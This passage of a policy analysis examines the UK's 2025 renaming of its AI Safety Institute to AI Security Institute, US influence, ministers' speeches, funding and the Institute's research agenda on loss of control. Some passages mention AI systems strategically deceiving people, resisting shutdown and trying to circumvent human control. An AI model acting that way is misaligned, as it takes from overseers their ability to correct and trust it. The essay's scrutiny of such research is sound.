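Ministers could argue for growth and still take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. Growth pays for hospitals and schools, and when a country is slow to adopt useful AI, some patients wait longer or die sooner. Using software to find blood clots or potholes does almost nothing to bring superintelligence closer. Clifford also wrote that the countries that build advanced AI will decide how it behaves, "including their approach to safety", so without important AI companies, Britain would have to accept other countries' decisions.

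One weakness in the argument about power is that a national champion would have to compete with American and Chinese companies, and competition is one reason developers might neglect safety. Starmer called AI "the global race of our lives". The argument about useful software is incomplete because ordinary systems can also lead to passive loss of control. Clifford wanted AI to become "core" to how government delivers services. He asked for careful evaluation of pilot projects, but did not discuss how officials would take decisions back once a whole service depended on AI.

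Shearer and Davies (2025), in *Code Dependency*, called Labour's early language on AI "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential". They feared that its approach would strengthen the monopolies of big technology companies and push public benefit aside. They were writing about market power, but a similar suspicion applies to how ministers treated the risk of catastrophe. By January 2025 ministers were counting £25 billion of private investment in data centres since the election, and they announced another £14 billion with the Plan, making a total 30 times the sum that Kyle had shelved in August. A government that needs such investment has a reason to avoid alarming people about AI. In its press release for the Plan, the government complained that "blockers" had controlled public discussion for too long, but the next lines are about planning permission and electricity, so it may have meant opponents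 of building.

Sunak's record is a problem for this theory. He courted the same companies and boasted of their London offices, yet still quoted a warning about extinction. The heads of those companies had signed the warning, so quoting it was very unlikely to offend them. The firms behind the £14 billion were building data centres and a technology hub, and they probably cared more about land and electricity than about a Prime Minister's views on superintelligence.

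Critics can answer that talk of catastrophe was less politically risky for Sunak, who had promised not to rush into regulation. Labour had promised a binding law, so whenever a Labour minister described the danger, someone could ask where the law was, and investors could wonder what would be in it. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from ministers' incentives. Confirming it would require evidence such as a draft speech with a passage on loss of control crossed out, or an official's note advising that the subject would worry investors.

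### A change of priority or a change of belief

If Labour ministers had come to think loss of control less likely, their officials' risk assessments would probably have changed between 2023 and 2025, or ministers would have overruled them. Ministers would also have had little reason to promise a law on what Kyle called the AI systems "of tomorrow and not today". If ministers had changed only their priorities, the assessments would have stayed much the same while the subject dropped out of their speeches and diaries. The best evidence of which happened would be the briefings Kyle received in July 2024, the Institute's bids for money and the Treasury's replies.

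The published documents fit a change in Labour's priorities better than a change in its view of the risk. Labour promised to make the Institute permanent, kept Clifford on its board, and accepted a Plan that predicted rapid progress in AI. It did not argue in any of its growth documents that the warnings of 2023 were mistaken.

Some ministers may also have had no firm belief to change. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, said that loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention", according to the House of Lords Library. Sunak had also reported what experts thought without giving his own estimate. Either man could have said this whether he privately thought the danger was real or remote.

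## The view that Britain followed Washington

Some observers thought Britain renamed the Institute to follow the United States. Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 with an administration that disliked talk of "AI safety", and 25 days later Peter Kyle took the word "safety" out of the Institute's name. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought the change was part of a new strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Rachovitsa (2025), a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, made the fullest case for this view in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, arguing that Britain had moved away from AI safety to align itself with American priorities.

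### From the White House to Paris

One of Trump's first acts was to rescind President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had set guardrails, including in areas that affect civil liberties. He did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden had created (Fortune, 2025). But the institute's position was weak, and it had no part in the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

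The Paris meeting followed the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and its hosts had prepared a joint statement for governments to sign. By Monday 10 February, American objections to the text were public. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that Kyle said that day that Britain was still negotiating, and that he called the United States an "unignorable force and one that we engage with absolutely".

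On Tuesday the US Vice-President, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", a reference to Britain's summit. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*).

He made several more specific complaints:

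- Excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.
- Some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which America "cannot and will not accept".
- Governments and companies had used AI to advance social agendas, and American AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- When a dominant company asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

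The last complaint resembled one that British campaigners had made about Sunak's summit in 2023, although they wanted more regulation and Vance wanted less. The laws he criticised by name were the EU's laws on online content and data protection. He did not complain about research into whether people could lose control of AI.

Vance was also more positive about security than about safety. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. He added that not all concerns about safety "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted this caveat with approval. A government that wanted to keep testing AI models without annoying Washington could have concluded from the speech that "security" was the better word.

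### Britain's refusal to sign

Sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed the Paris statement, but Britain and the United States did not. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the signatories wanted to make AI more accessible, keep its development transparent, safe, secure and trustworthy, and make it sustainable "for people and the planet".

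The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but objected that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal properly with harder questions about national security. Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber-security. A Downing Street spokesperson denied that Britain was following Trump, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest".

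America gave no official reasons, but Vance's speech suggests that it thought the statement leaned too far towards regulation. Britain complained that the statement was too vague. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons".

Critics doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. Britain had accepted a vague text before, though under a different government. At Bletchley it agreed to a much weaker text than its own draft to get 28 countries to agree. On the day of the refusal, the Prime Minister's spokesperson told journalists that officials "were not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's remarks of the day before, unless the spokesperson meant only that Washington had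 not formally explained its position.

Britain also had reasons to avoid a quarrel with Washington that week. Trump had just decided to put tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted good relations with him. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

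But ministers have kept to their explanation. President Macron said countries could still sign in the hours after the summit, but Britain did not. Five months later a culture minister, Twycross (2025), gave a Conservative peer the same two objections in almost the same words.

Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence of the government's view on losing control of AI. The House of Lords Library describes the statement as primarily about inclusivity and sustainability, so Britain was not rejecting a commitment to keep AI under human control when it refused to sign.

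### Three lines in Kyle's Munich speech

Axios (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported the new name on Thursday 13 February, two days after Vance spoke, and connected it with the Trump administration's wish to move away from safety as a primary goal. In a statement to the website, Kyle called AI "a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group in Washington, made the same connection that day. Its president, Brad Carson, said, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

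Kyle made the announcement on Friday at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Three passages in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* answer complaints that Vance had made in Paris. Kyle said that the Institute's staff "are not looking into freedom of speech" and do not decide what counts as bias. He also said that testing is "not a barrier to market access" and that US companies "have shown the lead in taking security risks seriously".

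Whether Kyle repeated these lines at home helps show whether he chose them for an American audience. The government issued a press release the same day. Ten days later Kyle made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, and wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025).

| Line | Munich speech | Press release | Statement to Parliament | Letter to Onwurah |
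|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute does not focus on free speech or bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing is no barrier to market access | Yes | No | No | No |
| US companies have led on security | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The line on market access looks most like a message for foreigners. The policy dated from 2023, when officials wrote that the Institute was not a regulator and would not decide whether companies could release a model. But three months before Munich, on 5 November 2024, the day of the American election, Kyle had told peers that a new law would create "a compulsion" for companies to submit models for testing before release, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024). He did not mention the law in Munich. Compulsory testing would not necessarily keep a product off the market, but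 an American company could easily see it as an obstacle.

The praise for US companies may also have been a polite way to introduce tests of Chinese systems. Immediately after it, Kyle said that the Institute had to examine all models "regardless of their jurisdiction of origin". Early in the speech he had cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised the industry a few weeks before, as an example of how suddenly innovation can come. The praise also suited the Institute because it could test American models only if their makers agreed.

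His tone on China had changed too. In November he had told peers that Britain should work with like-minded countries "and try as much as possible to engage with China". In Munich he said that success depended on "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". Three days earlier, Vance had warned that partnerships with authoritarian regimes are never worthwhile. DeepSeek's success could have caused the same change without Vance's warning.

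The line on free speech and bias appears in all four documents, so it was not just meant to please the audience in Munich. In the statement to Parliament, Kyle wrote that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That is not quite right, because the Institute's launch remit had included bias and misinformation, and Meyer noted that it had invited applications for grants to study such subjects. In November, when the chair of the Lords committee raised the danger of biased algorithms in public services, Kyle named the AI Safety Institute among the resources that would help government design its systems safely.

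Kyle told Onwurah that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and fair to use. That division of labour is reasonable, but it does not explain why he said, in each announcement of a security institute, that the institute would leave free speech alone. American politics is the most likely explanation, since few people in Britain had accused the institute of censorship, while censorship was one of Vance's main themes.

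### Washington renames its own institute

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name before the American institute had a new name to copy. On 19 February, five days after Kyle's speech, American news organisations reported that the Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute. Fortune judged that the institute was "effectively done for". It survived, and at the end of May Axios reported that officials planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, so at least some of Trump's officials were willing to keep "safety" more than three months after Britain had dropped it.

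On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop quoted his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but found that the centre's main role was largely unchanged. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for malign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

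Most of that list matches the British press release of February, which named chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Britain published its list first, so the resemblance cannot show that London copied Washington. Both governments may have chosen the risks that are easiest to justify as priorities.

The American campaign against the word "safety" also began before Trump's second term. In 2024 a congressional committee approved a bipartisan bill to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, which Axios described as part of an effort in Congress to rename the American institute. The campaign continued well after February 2025. The National (2026) reported that NIST had renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group launched with about 200 industry partners, to reflect goals that now included innovation and adoption.

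The clearest sign of coordination comes from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Rachovitsa writes that the United States and Britain proposed changing its name, and that the proposal failed. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tension by saying that "safety risks don’t suddenly disappear". But the United States stayed out of the network's second and third joint testing exercises, both of which Britain helped to lead.

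In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which provided for the two renamed institutes to work together. The deal came seven months after Kyle's speech, so it shows at most what Britain stood to gain from staying close to Washington, not that anyone had the deal in mind when choosing the Institute's name.

### When ministers chose the name

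The public record slightly narrows down when ministers decided to rename the institute. In November 2024 Kyle told peers that he would give the "safety institute" independence and a long-term future "because safety is so important". Ministers still used the old name on 13 January 2025, in their response to the Action Plan, but had a new one by 13 February. They may have made the decision between those two dates, as Trump took office, or made it earlier and saved the news for a speech, as governments often do.

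In the same announcement, Kyle launched a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, described joint work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and announced an agreement with Anthropic. Officials could hardly have arranged all this between Vance's speech on Tuesday and the announcement on Friday. They could have changed a name in that time, although even a small rebranding usually needs several people's approval.

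Britain also had its own reasons for using the word "security". The government had called AI a top-level security issue in 2021, the head of GCHQ had advised the Taskforce, and Ian Hogarth said in the press release that the Institute's focus "from the start has been on security". These facts make the new name easy to justify, but they had all been true for over a year, so they do not explain why ministers acted in February 2025.

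In Munich, Kyle took responsibility for the decision, saying "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute". He did not say there or in his letter to Onwurah when he had made it or who had suggested it. No insider account or released document that would answer these questions has come to light. Downing Street's denial concerned the Paris statement, not the Institute. The most useful evidence would be the advice that officials sent Kyle on the new name, with its date, and any record of conversations with the Americans about it.

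### Cause, timing and wording

Critics who say that Britain followed Washington may mean that the Institute would have kept its name if Trump had lost the election. This is possible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Trump's return was the most obvious change between November, when Kyle praised safety, and February, when he dropped the word. However, DeepSeek's rise in the same period gave ministers a separate reason to talk about security. Nobody has produced evidence of an American request, and Washington had not yet settled on a name for its own institute.

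A weaker claim is that ministers would have renamed the institute anyway and that American pressure made them do it sooner. Kyle's speech came three days after Vance's, which suggests a link. The Munich conference explains the timing at least as well, because its date was fixed long in advance and a security conference is an obvious place to launch a security institute.

The documents best support the claim about wording. Kyle said he had no interest in policing speech, and he reassured companies about market access only when speaking abroad. He also left out a law that he had described in detail on the day of the US election. Each choice has an innocent explanation, but together they suggest that he knew what the new administration disliked and took care to avoid it.

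This kind of influence explains little about how ministers treated the risk of losing control. The Americans were complaining about censorship, bias and regulation. Kyle gave way on the first two, but in the same speech he still warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Labour ministers also began to say less about the danger in July 2024, six months before Trump took office.

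## The view that only the Institute's name changed

When ministers and the Institute's leaders announced the new name on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle said that the Institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government replaced one word with a more accurate one, critics mistook this for a retreat, and there is no need to look for a motive.

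### The case for continuity

Much of the Institute's work had always been security work in the ordinary sense. In the founding document of November 2023, the UK Government listed four areas for early testing. The first was "dual-use capabilities", which can help attackers as well as honest users, for example in chemistry, biology, hacking or large-scale disinformation. Officials also wanted to know whether determined people could break a model's safeguards or exploit poorly protected weights.

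Loss of control was another of the four areas, and it stayed on the Institute's agenda after the name changed. In Munich, Kyle said that the Institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control". In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that one of the Institute's priorities was tracking the abilities that could help AI evade control, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The Institute's website lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. OECD analysts even wrote in *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) that the new name reflected "a broader mandate", though they dated the renaming a month too early and may not have looked into it closely.

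Most of what ministers announced in February 2025 was additional work, which did not require anyone to stop testing whether models could escape control. A criminal misuse team would study crime and security with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, and look for ways to stop abusers using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle said reports of such material had quadrupled in a year, and the government had just announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing it. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, to assess how far frontier models could help with science that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

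Kyle and Hogarth still overstated their case. The UK Government press release that quoted them also advertised a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute, which suggests that more than the name had changed. Security had probably been the Institute's main focus from the start, but it was never the only one. A year before the press release, Hogarth himself had listed societal impacts and autonomous systems alongside misuse and safeguards as the subjects of the Institute's testing.

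### Four documents about one decision

Kyle and his officials explained the renaming in a press release and a speech on 14 February, then in a written statement to Parliament and a letter to Chi Onwurah on 24 February. The four texts share many phrases, so their differences are a fair guide to how the explanation varied by audience. The table shows them alongside Sunak's warning of October 2023.

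| | Sunak's speech, October 2023 | Press release, 14 February 2025 | Kyle's Munich speech, 14 February 2025 | Statement and letter, 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Humanity "could lose control of AI completely" | None | Losing control "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs" | Risks may come from "the models themselves" |
| Place | Near the start, after misuse | – | In the last quarter, after misuse | Near the end, after misuse |
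| Hedges | "Most unlikely"; some experts think it will never happen | – | A "possibility"; the full extent of the risks is unknown | The same as in Munich |
| Attached policy | A new institute, a summit and no rush to regulate | A criminal misuse team and work with defence scientists | Testing that is "not a barrier to market access" | Testing of all models, wherever they come from |

In the press release, officials gave weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the Institute's work, but did not mention that it also studied loss of control.

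In Munich, Kyle gave three examples of the Institute's research: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and the ways AI could undermine human control. The other three texts also mention weapons and cyber-attacks, but have fraud and child sexual abuse in place of human control.

Kyle returned to the subject towards the end of the speech, saying that there were already "glimmers" of AI agents that could act of their own accord. He then cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead, as a warning that risks might come from the models as well as from malicious people. Britain could not ignore this, he said, while it was deploying AI across its economy and critical infrastructure. The two sentences about catastrophe came next.

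In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle repeated the passage about Bengio's report almost word for word, up to the point where he had said "catastrophic" in Munich. At that point he wrote instead that the Institute would be "critical to this mission". In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) introduced the same passage with "Finally" and stopped at the same point.

Somebody almost certainly cut the two strongest sentences, but the texts do not show why. The reason may be only that written statements are drier than speeches. Or someone in the department may not have wanted MPs to ask why, if ministers had to avoid this danger at all costs, the law they had promised had not appeared.

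The omission from the press release affected how journalists understood the change. The evening before the speech, Meyer wrote in Fortune that the Institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". The technology magazine Computing, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, reported that the Institute would drop "bias, free speech and the risks of AI" in favour of cyber-security and crime. Kyle's speech contradicted both reports on loss of control, but neither journalist could have known that from the press release.

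### Kyle's warning and Sunak's

Taken alone, Kyle's two sentences are stronger than anything Sunak said about control in his own words. Kyle didn't tell people not to lose sleep over it, as Sunak had. He also described the danger as less remote than Sunak, who had linked it to superintelligence. Kyle spoke of "advanced AI systems", particularly AGI, and connected them with agents that were starting to appear. His worry about losing "oversight" as AI spread through the economy comes close to the passive route to loss of control, which Sunak had left out.

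But "would be catastrophic" describes how bad an event would be, not how likely it is. A minister who put the chance at one in a million could say it sincerely. The sentence is therefore poor evidence that Labour thought the danger more likely than the Conservatives had.

Kyle devoted roughly 120 of the 1,270 or so words in his speech to losing control of AI, about the same share as Sunak. He placed the subject less prominently, after the growth plan, the Institute's new name and the figures on crime. Near the start, he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He did not say whom he meant, and he later relied on Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement.

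The two men differed most in how well their policies matched their warnings. Sunak thought the worst outcome unlikely and proposed to find out more, so his mild policy fitted his warning. Kyle said that Britain had to prevent that outcome "at all costs", which, taken literally, would justify compulsory tests or even a ban on building some systems. But he followed the phrase by promising that testing was "not a blocker to innovation", and he had already said that Britain could not discuss its results on models in public, though it would share them with allies. He proposed much the same policy as Sunak, so the phrase looks more like a speechwriter's emphasis than a commitment.

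### What the Institute gave up

Ministers openly narrowed the Institute's remit in one area, bias. In 2023 Sunak promised that it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Officials then wrote in the founding document that the Institute would look for biased outputs, systemic discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy.

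The Institute did some of this work. For the Bletchley summit, its researchers tested whether a language model's career advice changed with a teenager's sex or parents' jobs. They invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model, acting as the teenager's friend, to recommend a career. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published these results the following February, together with a test of image generators. Newer generators made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes, and some responded to a request for "a poor white person" with mostly non-white faces.

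Even then, bias was becoming less important to the Institute. In the same document, officials wrote that they would pay particular attention to AI's effects on people's psychology and on what they know and believe. In May 2024, with Sunak still in office, they announced the Institute's first technical blog post on its model evaluations. According to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the post described tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. The Institute seems to have done little on bias by the time Kyle ruled it out, so he may have been nearly right that day-to-day work would not change. But the Institute kept many of its tests confidential, so its publications cannot show for certain whether he was.

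The Institute kept some research on society. Its website lists work on how people could use AI to influence others' views and on how to make society more resilient as AI spreads. But Kyle removed the study of discrimination, along with any expectation that the Institute would return to it.

Dropping freedom of speech as a subject was stranger, because neither Sunak nor the founding document had included it in the Institute's work. The closest subject in its remit was misinformation.

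### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute made the most detailed complaint about bias. Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that he called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable" but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the Institute's scope. He thought it unclear whether anyone else had a plan to deal with it. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. It also reports that Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, feared ministers would leave decisions about training data to the most powerful internet platforms.

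Kyle replied that his department was handling bias elsewhere. The UK government had also left bias to other bodies when it planned the Bletchley summit. A division of labour makes sense, since a specialist in pathogens is unlikely to be the right person to study unfair lending.

But the reply came late and was incomplete. Officials named no other body in the press release, and when Fortune asked who would now monitor bias, the government did not answer before publication. Kyle did not name the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's AI assurance work until ten days later, and he did not say that either would test frontier models before release, as the Institute could. The arrangement might work for a company's recruitment software, but it leaves a gap if the bias is in the underlying model.

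Both men said the public was on their side, though neither cited a survey. Kyle thought the change matched what "most people would expect" of such an institute, while Birtwistle called it "out of step with what the public wants and expects".

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. Adversaries could exploit weaknesses in such models or extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the AI Security Institute would investigate, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that approved systems before they were ready. The AI Security Institute does not certify any model as safe, which partly answers this concern, but a ministry eager to use a model could still treat a completed test as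 approval.

Khlaaf had a stricter kind of test in mind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how engineers assess nuclear power by comparing its risks with a limit that society has accepted. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of the method, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI companies and safety organisations of using speculative "existential" risks to justify weaker standards, so AI Now was not asking ministers to talk more about losing control.

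The Center for Data Innovation had the opposite complaint, that the Institute had changed too little. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the Center's head of digital policy, Ayesha Bhatti, said ministers should have created an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good ways of using AI, but were instead "doubling down" on narrow risks. This supports Kyle's account a little, because even a critic who thought the government paid too much attention to danger saw no retreat from it.

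### A danger without a culprit

A subtler objection is that the word "security" makes people think of an enemy, so a danger from the system itself gets less public attention, even though the Institute still studied loss of control.

In engineering, safety and security mean different things. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, uses the British renaming to show Chinese engineers why they need separate words for them, since Chinese normally uses *anquan* for both. In Zhao's account, safety concerns whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security concerns whether outside threats will harm the system. A car whose sensors misjudge a situation has a safety problem even if every part works, while a car that a hacker can take over has a security problem. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intention, classing misaligned goals under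 safety, because nobody intends the harm, and deliberate attacks under security.

On either definition, a misaligned system that escapes control is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues quote the definition of security in Bengio's report as resilience to "technical interference", such as cyber-attacks or leaks of a model's code. The report counts misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen, under safety instead. Kyle used "security" differently from the engineers, to mean national security and protection from crime. National security can include dangers that nobody intends. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5 said in October 2025 that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

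The objection is therefore about what the word suggests to most people. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, raised it on the day of the renaming. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) argued that the Institute would now deal only with harms that have "a clear perpetrator", and compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It pointed out that AI systems had already deceived people strategically and resisted being shut down, and that people would probably hand them more and more decisions. If such systems malfunctioned in a water supply, an electricity grid or a financial market, the results could be devastating even without an attacker. The group was wrong about the Institute's scope, as Kyle's speech shows, but its mistake shows that even specialists in AI policy could read the government's announcement this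 way.

Kyle's choice of examples supports the objection. In Munich he described state-sponsored hackers, people planning violence, and fraudsters who had used a live deepfake to impersonate bank officials and steal $25 million. He called these "real, tangible harms, happening right now". He gave no example of a system acting against its overseers. Later ministers kept these priorities. In October 2025 Baroness Lloyd, answering a Lords question headed *AI Security Institute*, listed cyber, chemical and biological risks, then criminal misuse, and only then "risks from autonomous systems".

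There is also evidence against it. In three of the four documents, Kyle explicitly contrasted malicious people with the models themselves, so he evidently saw that "security" could leave something out and tried to correct this. Sunak had already put misuse first, and his government had started to write about "autonomy risks" in early 2024. Brad Carson, the American campaigner quoted by MacKenzie, thought that safety and security depended on each other: "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe".

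Ministers still faced criticism over the name change a year later. On 26 March 2026 Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the Lords that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the Institute while shifting its language from safety to growth. He asked why ministers were so reluctant to bring forward safety duties in an AI bill. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th March 2026* (2026) records that Baroness Lloyd responded by discussing safeguards in a planned scheme for testing AI under relaxed rules. She did not repeat Kyle's assurance that the Institute's work was the same.

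The effect of the new name is hard to separate from that of the press release. Meyer drew on both, introducing the Institute's narrower focus with "As its new name suggests". Reporters might have drawn much the same conclusion if officials had kept the old name and published the same list of crimes. But they would have found it much harder to write that the Institute had dropped the subject of losing control of AI if officials had quoted Kyle on it, even under the new name.

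## What was kept and what was dropped: research, money and the promised law

Peter Kyle's claim that the Institute's work would not change can be checked by comparing its budget, staff and research programme before and after February 2025. For the work most closely related to the risk of losing control of AI, the Institute now has more people and a more explicit programme than it had under Rishi Sunak, and probably more money. But by December 2026 ministers had not introduced the law on the most powerful models that Labour had promised before the election.

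### Money and staff

Ministers gave the Institute £240 million in the Spending Review of June 2025, which set departments' budgets for several years. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists the sum among allocations from a research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30. Spread evenly over those four years, it comes to £60 million a year.

The Taskforce received £100 million in 2023. Neil Lawrence told the Lords that this was meant to last five years. If so, it came to £20 million a year, and the budget has since tripled to £60 million. If the Taskforce and the early Institute instead spent it in two years, they had about £50 million a year, and inflation would cancel much of the rise. Ministers also seem to have kept the Conservative government's 2023 promise to repeat the Institute's 2024–2025 funding every year until the end of the decade, unless the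 Institute was already spending more than £60 million a year.

According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for growth. The Institute got 12% of that package, which also included up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit. In October 2023 Sunak had spoken of £100 million for the Taskforce and almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, so about a tenth of that total was for safety. The two packages are too different for an exact comparison, but they don't suggest that Labour reduced the Institute's share to pay for growth.

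The number of researchers rose more clearly. Ian Hogarth's team had 23 technical researchers in February 2024. DSIT (2026) put the technical staff at more than 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) counted roughly 100 employees in total in May, so the official figure may be slightly too high or may include people the newspaper left out. Either way, the team was about four times as large as in early 2024, although some of that growth probably came before the renaming.

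The AI Security Institute lists Adam Beaumont as its interim director. He was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, a background that fits the institute's new name. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, whom the Taskforce recruited in 2023, also advises the Prime Minister on AI.

### The research agenda of May 2025

DSIT released the Institute's new research agenda on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). The agenda came less than three months after Kyle's speech in Munich, so it is good evidence of what he meant.

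The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six fields of risk:

- cyber misuse
- science that can serve both good and harmful ends
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- AI's influence over people

Loss of control comes under autonomous systems, a field the Institute defined as covering misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action "without meaningful human oversight". Its researchers wanted to know whether the most advanced systems were controlled and aligned well enough, given their abilities, that they would either not try to cause a catastrophe or be unable to.

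Those are the two conditions, disposition and capability, that officials had set out in 2023. At its launch, the Institute planned mainly to test what models could do. By 2025 it also wanted to measure how inclined models were to act against people, including by trying to "permanently circumvent human control". It had already built 50 tests related to self-replication. The House of Lords Library describes further work on keeping AI systems under control and, separately, on aligning them with what people intend.

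The Institute did adjust to the government's priorities. The agenda opens with the government's plan for growth and says that risks must be dealt with "to build public trust". It names the American government among the main partners with whom the Institute shares its findings. It also says that the programme had changed in response to developments in AI and to "government and international priorities", which is an admission that politics had some effect on what the Institute studied. Bias is not among the six fields. Ministers who wanted the Institute to stop studying loss of control could also have said so at this point, but the agenda gives the subject more prominence than the February press release did.

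### Grants for alignment research

Most researchers who might solve the alignment problem work outside government, so the Institute also funds research elsewhere. Before the renaming, its main scheme was the Systemic Safety Grants Programme. Feryal Clark, the junior minister for AI, gave the limit as £200,000 per project in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2024).

In March 2025 the Institute launched a £5 million Challenge Fund. The UK government presented it as money for national security, with misuse as the main example, and said it would encourage firms to adopt AI. As in February, the publicity described only part of the work. Researchers could also apply to work on protecting critical systems from failure, and Turner reported in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* that human oversight of AI was another priority.

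The Institute then set up the Alignment Project, which deals with the problem directly. It offers research grants, computing power and venture funding for start-ups, and invites other governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute. In the UK government's press release for the project, Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". Officials also made the economic argument that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, lack of trust.

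That argument is stronger for alignment than for tests of runaway AI. Companies that buy AI agents want them to follow instructions, so research that makes systems follow their users' intentions is useful to those companies as well as to anyone worried about catastrophe. This may be why alignment did well under a government devoted to growth. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that alignment was "something we are supporting in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

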